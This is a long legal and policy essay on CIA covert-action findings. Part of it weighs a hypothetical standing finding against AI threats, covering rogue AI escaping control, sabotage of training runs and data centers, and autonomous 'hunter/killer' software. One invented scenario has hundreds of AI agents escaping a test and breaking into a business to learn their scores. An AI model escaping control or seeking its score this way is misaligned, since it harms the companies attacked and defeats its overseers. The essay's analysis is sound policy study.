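The October finding may be part of a wider grant of power. In *CIA escalates secret war on cartels with deadly operations inside Mexico* (CNN, May 2026), Bertrand, Cohen and colleagues report that Trump expanded the CIA's authority for lethal targeting and covert action across Latin America late in 2025. They do not make clear whether he did this in the Venezuela finding or in another document. If he used the Venezuela finding, it covers a much larger area than the first reports suggested. The Justice Department's opinion on the raid also cites a classified presidential directive for a government-wide campaign against cartels.

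CNN's sources said that CIA officers had taken part in deadly attacks on several cartel members in Mexico, most of them mid-level. One was Francisco Beltran, who was killed on 28 March 2026 by a bomb hidden in his car. The CIA called the report "false and salacious" without saying what was wrong with it, and Mexico's security secretary rejected any suggestion of lethal covert operations by foreign agencies. The claim that the CIA took part in the killings therefore rests on anonymous sources, but the agency's presence in Mexico is better established. In April its officers joined a raid on a drug laboratory in the state of Chihuahua, and President Claudia Sheinbaum complained that nobody had told her beforehand.

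If CNN's account is right, the CIA has moved from targeting cartel leaders to targeting the people below them, as it did with drone strikes in Pakistan. Ellis had described the approach in May 2025, when he said the agency had spent two decades in the war on terror learning to dismantle networks.

In 2026 the CIA also set up a task force on Cuba to divide the country's political elite and press it to replace hard-liners, according to Entous in *CIA sets up secret Cuba task force as Trump pressures Havana*. The task force is not allowed to enable lethal operations, but the president can change that at any time. Its staff include specialists in covert influence, whose work would normally need a finding, but Entous does not identify one. Officials might argue that the October finding covers Cuba because it is in the Caribbean, but only if Trump worded the objectives loosely enough to reach beyond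 Venezuela.

On 5 December 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe said that the people who planned and carried out the Venezuela operation were now working on Cuba. He urged Havana's leaders to avoid Maduro's fate, according to EFE's *Director de la CIA dice que los autores de operación contra Maduro* (2026).

### What public acknowledgment changed

Trump's acknowledgment made it easier to oppose the program in public. Members of Congress who receive a finding may not disclose it, but after 15 October any senator could discuss this one. On 16 October, Tim Kaine, Rand Paul and Adam Schiff introduced the resolution that the Senate narrowly rejected in November. Kaine said the announcements about covert action, together with the military planning, made him think an attack might be imminent.

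There is little sign that it strengthened review of individual operations. Trump did not release the text, and senators could learn nothing about its limits from the two reasons he gave. The intelligence committees gained no new powers from it. Just Security's *Will the Intelligence Committees Meet the Challenge of CIA Covert Action* urged them to use their existing powers but described the Republican majorities as unusually deferential to Trump.

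The Contrarian's *Turning the silent tool into a stage prop* warned that the announcement would give Venezuela time to protect its targets and prepare deceptions. Maduro's capture suggests that this advance notice helped him little, though the ships gathering offshore had already alerted him.

The CIA's operations could still count as covert action after the acknowledgment, although Kevin Govern, a law professor, called acknowledged covert activity an oxymoron in CERL's *“Acknowledged” covert activity and regime change plans for Venezuela?* The statutory test is whether the government intends to hide its role in a particular activity. On 15 October Trump disclosed only that the CIA had permission to act, so the agency could still hide its part in whatever it did next.

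The dock strike fits the definition less well. On the day of the strike, Trump told sailors by phone, "Now we're going after the land". Two days later he said on the radio that the United States had knocked out a "big facility", but would not say whether the CIA had done it. Under the statute, an action is covert only if the United States intends to hide its own role, not just which agency acted. If Trump decided to disclose the strike only afterward, it was covert when he approved it and needed a finding. If he had meant to announce it all along, his lawyers could argue that it was never covert action. Under that argument, the general duty to keep the intelligence committees informed would still apply, but the CIA could bomb a foreign port without the president signing a finding.

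## What a standing finding on AI threats would authorize

No presidential finding on AI threats appears to have been publicly reported by early December 2026. That is only weak evidence that none exists, since the 2018 cyber finding went unreported for about two years. A president might also see little need for one, because the cyber finding reportedly already lets the CIA attack computer networks in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which could include an AI developer's network.

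If a president wanted an AI finding, the CIA would probably write the first draft. It drafted the wider counterterrorism authority in 2001, and Hot Air's *Secret Trump order gives CIA more powers to launch cyberattacks* (2020) quotes the Yahoo News report's description of the cyber finding as "driven by the National Security Council and crafted by the CIA".

The government's public AI policies deal with other matters. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and revokes some of President Biden's restrictions, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum also directs agencies to guard advanced models and data centers from foreign adversaries, as DiMolfetta reported in *Trump memo pushes national security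 agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). In October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took charge of a task force with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026). The covert action statute requires the director, among other officials, to keep the intelligence committees informed. If an AI finding followed, Clayton would be reporting to Congress on secret measures against a threat he had also described to the White House.

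### Proposals for sabotage and for stopping a rogue AI

The best-known discussion of sabotage is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that a state trying to dominate others through advanced AI should expect rivals to sabotage its projects, and that this prospect can deter it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They discuss methods ranging from spying and secret cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centers.

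*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) examines a similar situation, in which the threat of sabotage alone might keep AI progress slow. This would be stable only while countries could see what their rivals were building and interfere with it. Both conditions probably hold today, because training the most advanced models takes many thousands of specialized chips, but according to the paper, this could change.

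Covert action is an awkward fit for this kind of deterrence because the rival needs to know who is making the threat, and the government hides its role. A developer whose work fails for no clear reason may blame its own engineers or the wrong country. Secret sabotage could still delay a project, and delay is probably a more realistic aim for a finding than deterrence.

A second group of proposals concerns AI systems that escape human control. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered last-resort measures that the United States could take alone, worldwide and at short notice. He concluded that existing tools were unlikely to work reliably and that some would do enormous damage themselves. He recommended more research, planning with other countries before a crisis and, above all, prevention.

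Some RAND researchers would rely on defense. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the United States more resilient whatever course AI development takes, without trying to restrict its pace. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urges governments and developers to build stronger safety cultures and more secure systems. The government could do most of this openly, without a finding.

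### Two invented AI findings

Suppose that an AI system called Lantern has escaped its developer's control and is attacking American computer networks from servers abroad. A narrow finding might read:

> The CIA may disable the AI system Lantern on the foreign servers named in the annex, to stop its attacks on American networks. The CIA may use only computer operations and may not endanger life. The president must approve the final plan. This authority ends after 90 days.

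A broad finding might read:

> To protect the United States and its interests, the CIA may disrupt or disable AI systems or projects posing a serious threat. It may act in any foreign country and use any lawful means that its director considers suitable. The director may approve operations and delegate that power. This authority remains in force until a president withdraws it.

Both texts would probably satisfy the statute if they included the usual determinations and list of agencies. The broad text resembles the 2001 memorandum's "continuing, serious threat" standard, but it covers software and organizations instead of people. Like the declassified parts of that memorandum, it sets no standard of proof.

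The table applies both findings to five measures, beginning with the least forceful.

| Measure | Under the narrow finding | Under the broad finding | Notice to Congress | Main legal doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering intelligence on a foreign AI project | Needs no finding. The CIA approves it under its ordinary rules. | The same | Under the general duty to report intelligence activities | When spying turns into preparation for sabotage |
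| Disabling a runaway system on foreign servers | Allowed on the named servers. The president approves the plan. | Allowed. The director or a delegate approves. | Narrow: the finding itself gives notice. Broad: required if the operation is a significant undertaking. | Whether this counts as covert action at all |
| Disrupting a foreign developer's training run | Outside its scope. The president would need to sign a new finding. | Allowed if the project poses a "serious threat". The director or a delegate approves. | Narrow: with the new finding. Broad: probably required. | What makes an unfinished model a threat |
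| Sabotaging a data center | Outside its scope. The president would need to sign a memorandum of notification or a new finding. | Probably allowed. The director or a delegate approves. | Narrow: with the new document. Broad: almost certainly required. | Whether "lawful" includes international law |
| An operation likely to cost lives | Forbidden. The president would need to sign a new document. | Uncertain. On paper, the director could approve it. | Narrow: with the new document. Broad: very hard to justify omitting. | How the assassination ban applies to people who build AI |

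### Gathering intelligence

The CIA could spy on a foreign AI project without either finding. The government can examine some American models without spying. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a federal standards agency access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not include every leading American company, and a foreign developer may have no reason to offer similar access.

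The law is hard to apply because an officer who can read files inside a developer's network may also be able to change them. *Military Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (2012) argues that the accountability rules depend on clear distinctions between intelligence collection, covert action and military activity, and that these distinctions are incoherent. The statute identifies spying by the activity's primary purpose, which can change while the officer's access stays the same.

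Under the narrow finding, someone at the CIA has to notice when watching a project turns into disrupting it, because the agency would have authority to interfere only with Lantern. The broad finding allows the agency to do both to a threatening project, so officers have less reason to ask when they moved from watching to disrupting.

### Disabling a runaway system

The narrow finding authorizes the CIA to disable Lantern only on the named servers. If Lantern copies itself to a server in another country, the CIA can't act against that copy until the president widens the finding. The broad finding would let officers pursue Lantern anywhere abroad, and the director or a delegate could approve each step. A shutdown in a friendly country could do serious diplomatic harm, so the CIA would often have to treat it as a significant undertaking.

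Lawyers might disagree about whether this is covert action. The statute covers activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad, but the purpose here is to stop a program from attacking American computers. If Lantern were running on a few rented machines, the argument that no finding is needed would be fairly good. It would be weaker if the shutdown also halted a large foreign company's business. Since the CIA cannot legally spend money on covert action without a finding, a cautious lawyer would ask for one.

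The armed forces could often do the same job without a finding, under the 2018 law on military hacking. In *Cyberattacks and the Covert Action Statute*, Brecher (2012) noted that the military and the intelligence agencies disagreed about whose rules governed cyberattacks, and argued that the covert action statute should apply unless Congress had separately authorized force against the target. Congress decided otherwise for the military in 2018, so the president could avoid the finding process by giving Lantern to Cyber Command.

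The United States could also ask the company that owns the servers to disconnect them. Under a sentence in the 1990 bill, asking a foreign government or private citizen to conduct a covert action for the United States would itself have been a covert action. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that this sentence was President George H. W. Bush's main reason for vetoing the bill. Bush feared that it would discourage diplomats from discussing sensitive projects, and the 1991 act left it out.

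American officials can therefore probably ask, without a finding, whether an ally or a hosting company would help. If the company then secretly shut down Lantern on behalf of the United States, the president would need a finding that disclosed the use of an outsider. The narrow finding above does not disclose this.

### Disrupting a training run

A training run is the long computation, often lasting weeks or months, that produces a new AI model. Suppose a company in an allied country is training a model that CIA analysts think could help users make biological weapons. The narrow finding gives the agency no authority over this company. A memorandum of notification would not be enough to add the company to the finding, at least under the 1993 directive, because preventing a future weapon is a different objective from stopping Lantern's attacks.

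The broad finding covers "projects", so the CIA would need only to conclude that a company's project to build an AI model posed a serious threat. Its analysts would be predicting what a model that did not yet exist could do, what safeguards the company would add, and what its customers would do. The company might disagree in good faith with all three predictions, but neither the finding nor the statute gives it a chance to respond.

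The company might also be competing with American developers. The word "interests" in the broad finding could cover America's lead in AI, and nothing in section 503 expressly forbids a covert action that benefits American business. Officials might sincerely believe that American companies are safer custodians of advanced AI, which would make it easy to describe a commercial rival as a danger.

The president would probably have to notify Congress of the operation because an ally that discovered it would be furious. But if the president had delegated approval, the CIA would first have to recognize that the operation was significant enough to report. A legislator might then ask why the United States had not simply told the ally what it knew.

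### Sabotaging a data center

If the CIA damages a data center to stop an AI system or project, it may also affect the records of hospitals, banks and government offices, some of them American. If Lantern were running in the data center, the president could probably widen the narrow finding with a memorandum, because the objective would stay the same. Sabotage to stop a different system would need a new finding.

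The scope of the broad finding depends largely on the meaning of "any lawful means". The U.S. Code bars a finding from authorizing a violation of the Constitution or a federal statute but does not mention treaties or other international law. A lawyer could therefore conclude that sabotage in a friendly country was lawful under American statutes even if it breached that country's sovereignty, though another could read "lawful" to cover international law too. Sabotaging a building owned by an American company might also raise constitutional questions about property.

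The director could approve physical sabotage under the broad finding, but there is little doubt that Congress would have to be notified. Sabotage could endanger workers, do serious diplomatic harm and expose the people who gave the CIA access, so it could not sensibly be considered routine under the six statutory factors.

### An operation likely to cost lives

The narrow finding forbids endangering life. The broad one does not mention killing, and its drafters might have preferred not to discuss it. Executive Order 12333 bans assassination, so the CIA's lawyers would have to decide whether the order allowed the operation.

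In 1998 government lawyers reasoned that killing Osama bin Laden would be self-defense because he posed an imminent threat. That reasoning applies poorly to an AI engineer who means no harm and whose model might become dangerous next year. Congress also authorized military force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, but has passed no comparable law on AI developers. "Any lawful means" therefore probably excludes the planned killing of a researcher.

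A standing finding on AI threats may not exclude an operation that targets a machine but will probably kill a guard, or a patient whose hospital depends on the same servers. These deaths would not clearly violate the assassination ban. A director would have strong personal reasons to ask the president first, but the finding would not require it. President George W. Bush apparently did not specifically approve the 2002 strike in Yemen.

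The president would have to consider the risk to life when deciding whether to notify Congress, but could limit the notice to eight congressional leaders.

Under the broad finding, the CIA could shut down Lantern, then disrupt its developer's next training run, and then sabotage its data center without the president signing anything further. If the 1993 directive is still in force, it would require new memoranda for changes of this kind. CIA lawyers would review each step, but the finding's wording already allows most of it. Congress should hear of the later steps before they begin. Under the narrow finding, the president would have to make a new decision at each stage.

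### What counts as an AI threat

The target of a covert action would be hard to identify. Suppose a foreign company was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Several hundred of them escaped the test and broke into an American business, apparently to learn how the foreign company was scoring them.

Officials applying the broad finding could treat either the attacking agents or their underlying model as the "AI system". If they targeted the agents, the company could start new ones from the same model. If they targeted the model, the CIA might also cut off customers who were using it for ordinary work. Officials could instead treat the company as a threatening "project", although it might have been running the test to find this problem.

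Officials would also have to decide whether the threat was serious. Several hundred agents had worked together to enter a real company's systems, which their developer had not intended. But the agents were trying to learn their scores, which does not sound like an enemy's goal, and the damage might be small. Officials could reasonably disagree about whether this was an embarrassing accident or a warning of catastrophe.

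Existing definitions of loss of control offer limited help. Vermeer defines it as AI systems operating outside human control in ways their developers or users did not intend. The invented break-in would seem to meet that definition, although his paper deals only with catastrophic cases. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Pistillo 2025), a report for the AI safety organization Apollo Research, lists a California law, a US Senate bill and a European code of practice that require developers to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control. A broad definition does little harm if it only makes a company write a risk assessment, but under a finding it would determine whose computers the CIA could attack.

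Officials may also not know whether an AI system is acting alone. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran in 2025, in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. The players first faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

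The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and prepared for trouble elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They could not do all of these at once. A finding on "AI threats" would cover both a system that Beijing controlled and one it was trying to stop, but secret sabotage in China might wreck the cooperation needed in the second case.

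### How AI threats differ from al Qaeda

Congress would have stronger rights to information under an AI finding than it had in September 2001. It tightened the notice rules in 2010, and the president must now also record which legislators received each finding or notification and when. Such records would help avoid disputes like those over the CIA's detention program, in which some briefings left almost no written record.

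The subject of the finding, however, would be much less definite than al Qaeda, which had leaders and members. CIA officers sometimes misidentified them, but whether someone belonged to al Qaeda was usually a matter of fact. Officials would classify an AI project as a threat based on a forecast, and two well-informed analysts can disagree about a forecast without either having made a factual error.

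The meaning of "serious threat" would also change as the technology did. A system that looked alarming when the president signed the finding might be ordinary three years later, and by then many small companies might be able to build something more dangerous. The number of possible targets could grow from a handful to hundreds without anyone changing the finding. The CIA widened its use of the 2001 memorandum by accepting weaker evidence about people, but progress in AI could widen the authority even if the CIA applied its standard consistently.

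Most possible targets would be companies, some of them in allied states and with American investors, suppliers or customers. The United States could ask those allies for help from their police, courts and regulators, an option counterterrorism officers often lacked in Taliban-ruled Afghanistan. A secret attack on a company in an allied country would therefore need a better explanation of why open methods had failed, but the broad finding does not require one.

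In some respects an AI finding might be less dangerous than the 2001 memorandum. Most of the five measures act on machines, and a company can often restore a server from a backup. Large data centers are also easier to identify than people in hiding, so the CIA would be less likely to repeat a mistake like the detention of Abu Hudhaifa, whom it took for someone else. These advantages would shrink if dangerous AI could run on small, scattered computers.

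### When software chooses the targets

The CIA might also use AI to carry out the finding. Vermeer considered a still speculative option he calls "hunter/killer AI", which would search networks for a rogue system and remove it. He thought it might have to act very independently to defeat a capable opponent, which could be incompatible with keeping it under human control.

A programmer could give such software the list of servers in the narrow finding's annex and make it stop when it reached any other machine. The broad finding has no such list, only the phrase "AI systems or projects posing a serious threat," so either the software would have to judge what was a threat, or a person would have to judge each case while the rogue system kept moving.

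Section 503 does not address software that selects targets. It applies to government departments and to the employees and contractors who take part in a covert action. Software is presumably a tool that those people use, like a missile. But a CIA officer who fires a missile has normally chosen the target. In the detention program, that choice passed down to officers in the field. An agency that let software choose which servers to target would be delegating the choice further, to software that an inspector general could not discipline.

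The notice rules would also be hard to apply. If the significant undertaking is the decision to release the software, the president could notify Congress once, before anyone knew where the software would go. If each new country counts separately, the software might enter six countries before an official had considered the first. Patel points out in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025) that reporting rules such as those for covert action assume separate, identifiable actions, while AI systems may run all the time. Congress would have to decide which of the systems' decisions or incidents it wanted reported.

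Patel was reviewing *The Double Black Box* by Ashley Deeks, a law professor who studies secret national security decisions. Deeks explains that classification already hides these decisions from outsiders, and that AI can hide the reasons for them even from the officials involved. She warns that American and foreign cyber tools could clash and escalate to armed conflict without any person deciding to start one.

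Using software to identify threats would weaken the legal review that usually survives under a broad finding. A CIA lawyer can ask an officer why a server looked threatening, but if the officer answers that the software gave it a high score, the lawyer may have no good way to check that score. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* also gives limited technical knowledge as a reason officials and their lawyers may fail to examine these tools properly. Secrecy makes this worse because fewer people could notice a mistake.

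Deeks has proposed that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI with a law modeled on the covert action statute. According to Carnegie Mellon University, she reasoned that people can usually agree on procedures more easily than on substantive limits. The proposal is sensible, but the history of broad findings suggests that requiring the president's signature would add little if one signature could cover every later use of a system.

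James E. Baker was the National Security Council's legal adviser in the 1990s and co-wrote a book on regulating covert action. In *The Centaur's Dilemma*, Baker (2020) considers whether officials should try to run the national security decision process at machine speed. According to a review in Lawfare, he thinks national security law has three purposes: to grant authority and set its boundaries, to provide a process for decisions, and to express the nation's values. The broad AI finding would grant authority but hardly limit it, and would leave almost all of the process to the CIA.

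The number of operations could also rise. Sulmeyer (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on what cyber operations achieve, and that AI will ease that shortage. The CIA reportedly carried out at least a dozen operations in the first two years of the 2018 finding. If software did much of the expert work, the agency might attempt hundreds, and officials might be tempted to treat each one as too small to report.

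### The case for authority in advance

The best reason to sign an AI finding before a crisis is that the CIA cannot build everything it needs on the day the crisis begins. Without a finding, officers may plan but may not spend money on the covert action itself, which could include paying people abroad to be ready to interfere with a system. That work might take months. A president who waited for Lantern to escape could sign a well-written finding within an hour and still lack the means to carry it out.

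A runaway system might copy itself across several countries before the National Security Council could meet. The narrow finding would then fail when it was most needed, because Lantern would have left the named servers. In one of the RAND exercises, players warned that a rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. The CIA director might then be unable to reach the president, in which case delegated approval would let someone act.

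Officials may also make better decisions before an emergency than during one. Bush approved the first secret prison in 2002 after only a few days of planning and without the usual interagency advice. If the government had written detailed rules months earlier, diplomats, lawyers and legislators could have objected while there was still time to change them. An AI finding written before a crisis could give them time to object to its rules.

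The RAND exercises support this argument. In all four, players wanted to counterattack the rogue AI but did not know how. They asked for a detailed response plan, means of attacking a rogue system, and rules of engagement for an opponent that was not a person or a state. About a third of the 50 participants were current or former government officials. The evidence is modest, though, because the designers wrote a scenario in which the AI was already spreading everywhere, which would naturally make players wish they had prepared.

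Clear authority might prevent excessive force. Clinton's changing orders on bin Laden left officers unsure what they could do. An officer who knows that disabling one server is lawful may do it early, before the only option left is to damage a whole data center.

These are strong arguments for preparing to stop a runaway system, but not all of that preparation requires a finding as broad as the one above. The president can already make an oral decision in an emergency, although that cannot replace months of preparation or help if nobody can reach the president. The armed forces can prepare some cyber operations without a finding. Players in the RAND exercises also identified steps that would help no matter who was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating compromised data centers, and the government can prepare most of these openly.

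The arguments are much weaker for the other forceful measures. A training run usually lasts long enough for the president to consider whether to disrupt it, and a data center takes even longer to build. Delay might allow a dangerous project to finish, but the CIA would normally have had weeks to present its evidence. The need for speed also doesn't justify letting the director approve an operation likely to kill people at a company that has attacked nobody.

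## Ways to limit a standing finding

A president who wants the CIA ready for a runaway AI system can grant it standing authority with limits. The finding or a statute can set how long the authority lasts, what it covers and which later decisions must go back to the president. Presidents and Congress have tried or considered most of these limits before, and officials have found ways around many of them.

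### Automatic expiry

In November 1987 the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair (1987) recommended that every finding "shall cease to be operative after one year" unless the president certified that it was still in the national interest. They also wanted the executive branch and the intelligence committees to review all covert operations frequently. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1988* (1988) quotes their statement that operations "must be fully reported, not cloaked by broad Findings".

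The one-year limit was the eighth of 27 draft recommendations that Raul (1987) summarized for the White House counsel in *Declassification of Report*. Congress later enacted several of the others, such as written findings and the ban on retroactive approval, but not this one. Senator William Cohen had introduced the main Senate bill on covert action in September 1987, before the investigators reported. The Senate Intelligence Committee approved an amended version by 13 votes to 2 and listed seven of the investigators' recommendations that it reflected, but the one-year limit was not among them. The Senate passed the bill in 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006), but it never became law.

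Perhaps a statutory limit seemed unnecessary because the Reagan White House had put a similar rule in its 1987 directive, the forerunner of the 1993 cancellation rule. But a later president can change a directive, and officials may not know it exists. When the Senate committee asked Donald Regan, the White House chief of staff, about the directive in force during the Iran arms sales, he said he did not know about it.

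The investigators' version was also stricter than Reagan's. A finding would have lapsed after a year even if its review was unfinished, and the president could not have avoided the deadline by directing "otherwise."

A recent fight over surveillance suggests that it matters who must renew an authority. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants, but only until a date set by Congress. In June 2026 a House vote to extend it failed (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*), and it expired that month for the first time. By November its supporters hoped to revive it through the annual defense bill, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026).

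Opponents could let section 702 lapse because renewal needed a majority in both chambers, but renewing a finding takes only the signature of the president whose administration is using it. A busy president might renew twenty findings in an afternoon. Expiry would therefore rarely end a program that the White House likes, but it would end forgotten ones and put a recent signature on the rest. It would work better if the president had to receive a list of every operation since the last renewal before signing again. An expiry date would cause almost no delay, since everyone knows it in advance.

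### Named targets and the 2001 force authorization

Naming the target is the simplest way to limit a finding's reach, but it also slows action the most. Clinton's memoranda named bin Laden, and George W. Bush had to sign a separate finding for Imad Mughniyah. A finding that lists an AI system's servers is out of date once the system copies itself. Drafters can avoid that problem by describing the target instead, but officials may then interpret the description too broadly.

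The Authorization for Use of Military Force shows how far a public authority can be stretched. Bush signed it on 18 September 2001, the day after his secret memorandum. It allowed force against "those nations, organizations, or persons he determines planned, authorized, committed, or aided" the attacks of 11 September, or harbored those responsible. It named no country and set no end date, but its link to one set of attacks seemed to limit it.

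Successive administrations read the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force to cover "associated forces" of al Qaeda, a phrase that does not appear in the text. In 2014 the Obama administration applied it to the Islamic State, although al Qaeda had publicly broken with that group months earlier. In 2016 the administration treated all of al-Shabaab, a Somali group founded after 2001, as an associated force. American troops relied on the authorization in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Yemen, Somalia and Libya.

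This law was public, and many people objected to how presidents used it. Members of Congress repeatedly introduced bills to repeal or replace it, and judges examined whether it allowed the government to hold particular prisoners at Guantanamo Bay. But Congress as a whole mostly went along, and in a law signed at the end of 2011 it accepted "associated forces" as a category for detention. Publishing a finding would therefore help critics argue that officials had gone beyond it, but would probably not stop officials from doing so.

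The weak point in the 2001 text was the phrase "he determines", which let the person using the authority also decide whom it covered. A finding can separate these two powers by letting the CIA director act against targets that meet a factual test, while only the president may add a new kind of target.

### Listed means

A list of permitted methods gives a CIA lawyer a firmer standard than "any lawful means". Such a list would have helped in the 2001 memorandum, which allowed detention, because officials treated waterboarding as part of questioning detainees. The list should state that it is complete, so that nobody can add a method by calling it a natural part of one already listed.

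Officials can also get around a list by giving the work to someone else. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), section 613 of the bill would bar intelligence agencies from supporting offensive hacking by private groups, unless those groups act under the agencies' or the president's authority. The exception is large, because Trump signed his memorandum on private companies a week after the committee published its report, and a company working under it could argue that it had presidential authority.

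Lists of permitted methods slow officers down when the best method isn't listed, even if it is gentler than those that are. Drafters can avoid most of this delay by allowing any computer operation whose effects officers can reverse and listing only the harsher methods individually.

### Steps reserved for the president

One limit lets officers start without the president but requires them to go back to him before they do something more serious. The directives of 1987 and 1993 did roughly this by requiring a new memorandum when an operation changed enough. Their weakness was that words like "substantially" and "significant" left officials to decide for themselves whether a change was big enough. In 1982 Poindexter settled the question about aid to Edén Pastora with a one-line note saying that the earlier finding covered it.

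A step is harder to dispute if it depends on a fact, such as damage to a building, the loss of a hospital's computers or the passing of 72 hours. Officials could still split a large operation into pieces that each stay below the threshold, so the finding should require them to count operations against the same target together. They could also ask the president to approve every step on the first day. The finding can prevent this by requiring the CIA to report what each step achieved before the president considers the next.

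The 1988 Senate bill applied a limited version of this idea to secrecy. It would have let a president notify only four congressional leaders of an extremely sensitive operation, but the president would have had to personally reconsider that choice every week and send the leaders a statement each time.

This limit slows action, though usually only a little, since the president can decide orally in an emergency. The danger is that nobody can reach the president, so the first response should not depend on getting through.

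### A new president's review

A finding could also lapse soon after an inauguration unless the new president signs it. Obama's officials voluntarily reviewed the covert programs they inherited in 2009. A mandatory rule would make the new president take responsibility for keeping an authority that someone else designed, perhaps for a threat that has since changed.

A rule that findings lapse when a new president takes office, unless renewed, would add only a few months' protection if every finding already expired after a year. It would matter more for findings that last several years. New presidents depend on the CIA to explain what they have inherited, and one who has been in office for a week is unlikely to cancel a program that the agency's director calls vital. A grace period of about 60 days would give the new national security staff time to read the file and keep operations from stopping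 on inauguration day.

### Written reports after each use

A report written after an operation does not delay it, and should record who approved the operation, the evidence against the target, and what happened, including harm to anyone else. In June 1986 Casey accepted a rule of this kind for one type of change. In an addendum to his 1984 agreement, the CIA agreed to describe to the Senate Intelligence Committee any case in which another agency or a foreign government was to give a covert operation substantial, nonroutine support.

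Reports help only if the people who write them are forthcoming, and the CIA told the Senate committee about the mining of Nicaragua's harbors in one obscure sentence. Officials can also drop a requirement, as Pavitt did in one region with Tenet's order to put detention decisions in writing. If that rule had been in the finding, canceling it would at least have required a presidential decision.

"Each use" is hard to define when software attacks thousands of servers. One answer is to require a report whenever someone releases the software or changes its instructions, with a daily account of what it did. The Senate's 2027 bill would require some reporting of this kind. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, section 705 would require recurring reports on any novel use of AI before the intelligence agencies deploy it. Section 702 would require a review of how the agencies use AI to choose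 targets for lethal force, and section 707 would fund research into whether their use of AI could cause accidental escalation.

These provisions would help Congress understand the tools, but they would not change what a finding must contain or how long it lasts. They had not become law by early December 2026. The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) approved the bill 14 to 3 in May, and the House Intelligence Committee (2026) passed its own version in July.

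### Independent inspection

The Iran-Contra investigators thought the CIA's inspector general lacked the "manpower, resources or tenacity" to uncover key facts. They recommended an independent inspector general confirmed by the Senate. Senator Arlen Specter had proposed one in a 1987 bill that would also have imposed a mandatory jail term for lying to Congress. Senator John Glenn wanted the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, to examine CIA programs too. Congress created the independent inspector general in 1989.

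The investigators also wanted the intelligence committees to hire auditors. By 1990 the Senate Intelligence Committee had an audit staff and was reviewing all covert action programs every quarter.

An inspector can compare reports with the original cables and interview the people who sent them, which few legislators have time to do. But inspectors have to know that a program exists, and the CIA's inspector general learned of secret detention only after Gul Rahman's death. By law, the CIA director can also stop an inspector general's inquiry to protect vital national security interests, but must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees. A finding could require every report to go to the inspector general, who would then know about the program, but the director could still stop an inquiry into it.

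Inspecting operations afterward does not delay them. For AI operations, the CIA would have to keep the software's records, and inspectors would need to be able to read them.

### Refusal of funds

Control of funding is Congress's strongest tool, but it works slowly. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from its contingency reserve, as Cumming explains, and does not need Congress's approval to draw on it. Congress can refuse money when the agency asks to refill the reserve, but a computer operation might be over long before then.

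Secrecy further weakens Congress's power to cut a program. If the president tells only eight members, critics say, those members cannot "take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss the matter with colleagues. They would also struggle to persuade those colleagues to cut a program they are not allowed to describe.

A determined White House may also raise money elsewhere. After the Boland cutoff, officials secretly raised $34 million for the Contras from other countries, and private donors gave another $2.7 million, according to the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair. North's associates ran the effort through a private organization called "the Enterprise", which had its own aircraft, airfield, ship and Swiss bank accounts. The law now requires a finding before officials spend money from any source on covert action, but a standing finding would already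 satisfy it. A funding ban therefore has to expressly cover foreign and private money.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections (Curlee 2026, *After Good Faith*), so from January they could refuse new money for a program they dislike. Forbidding the use of money Congress has already provided is harder, because it requires a law, which the president can veto.

A more precise version would fund the first response but withhold money for each later step until the president has approved and reported it. Congress could set that condition, but it could not give a committee the final say, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress has to pass a law to block executive action.

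### The constitutional objection

The executive branch has long argued that some limits on covert action are unconstitutional. In December 1987, Charles Cooper of the Justice Department told the Senate committee that a fixed notice deadline without exceptions would infringe the president's authority over extremely sensitive operations. According to Raul (1987), in *Declassification of Report/House Minority*, House Republicans went further and argued that Supreme Court precedents protected many of the central actions in the Iran-Contra affair.

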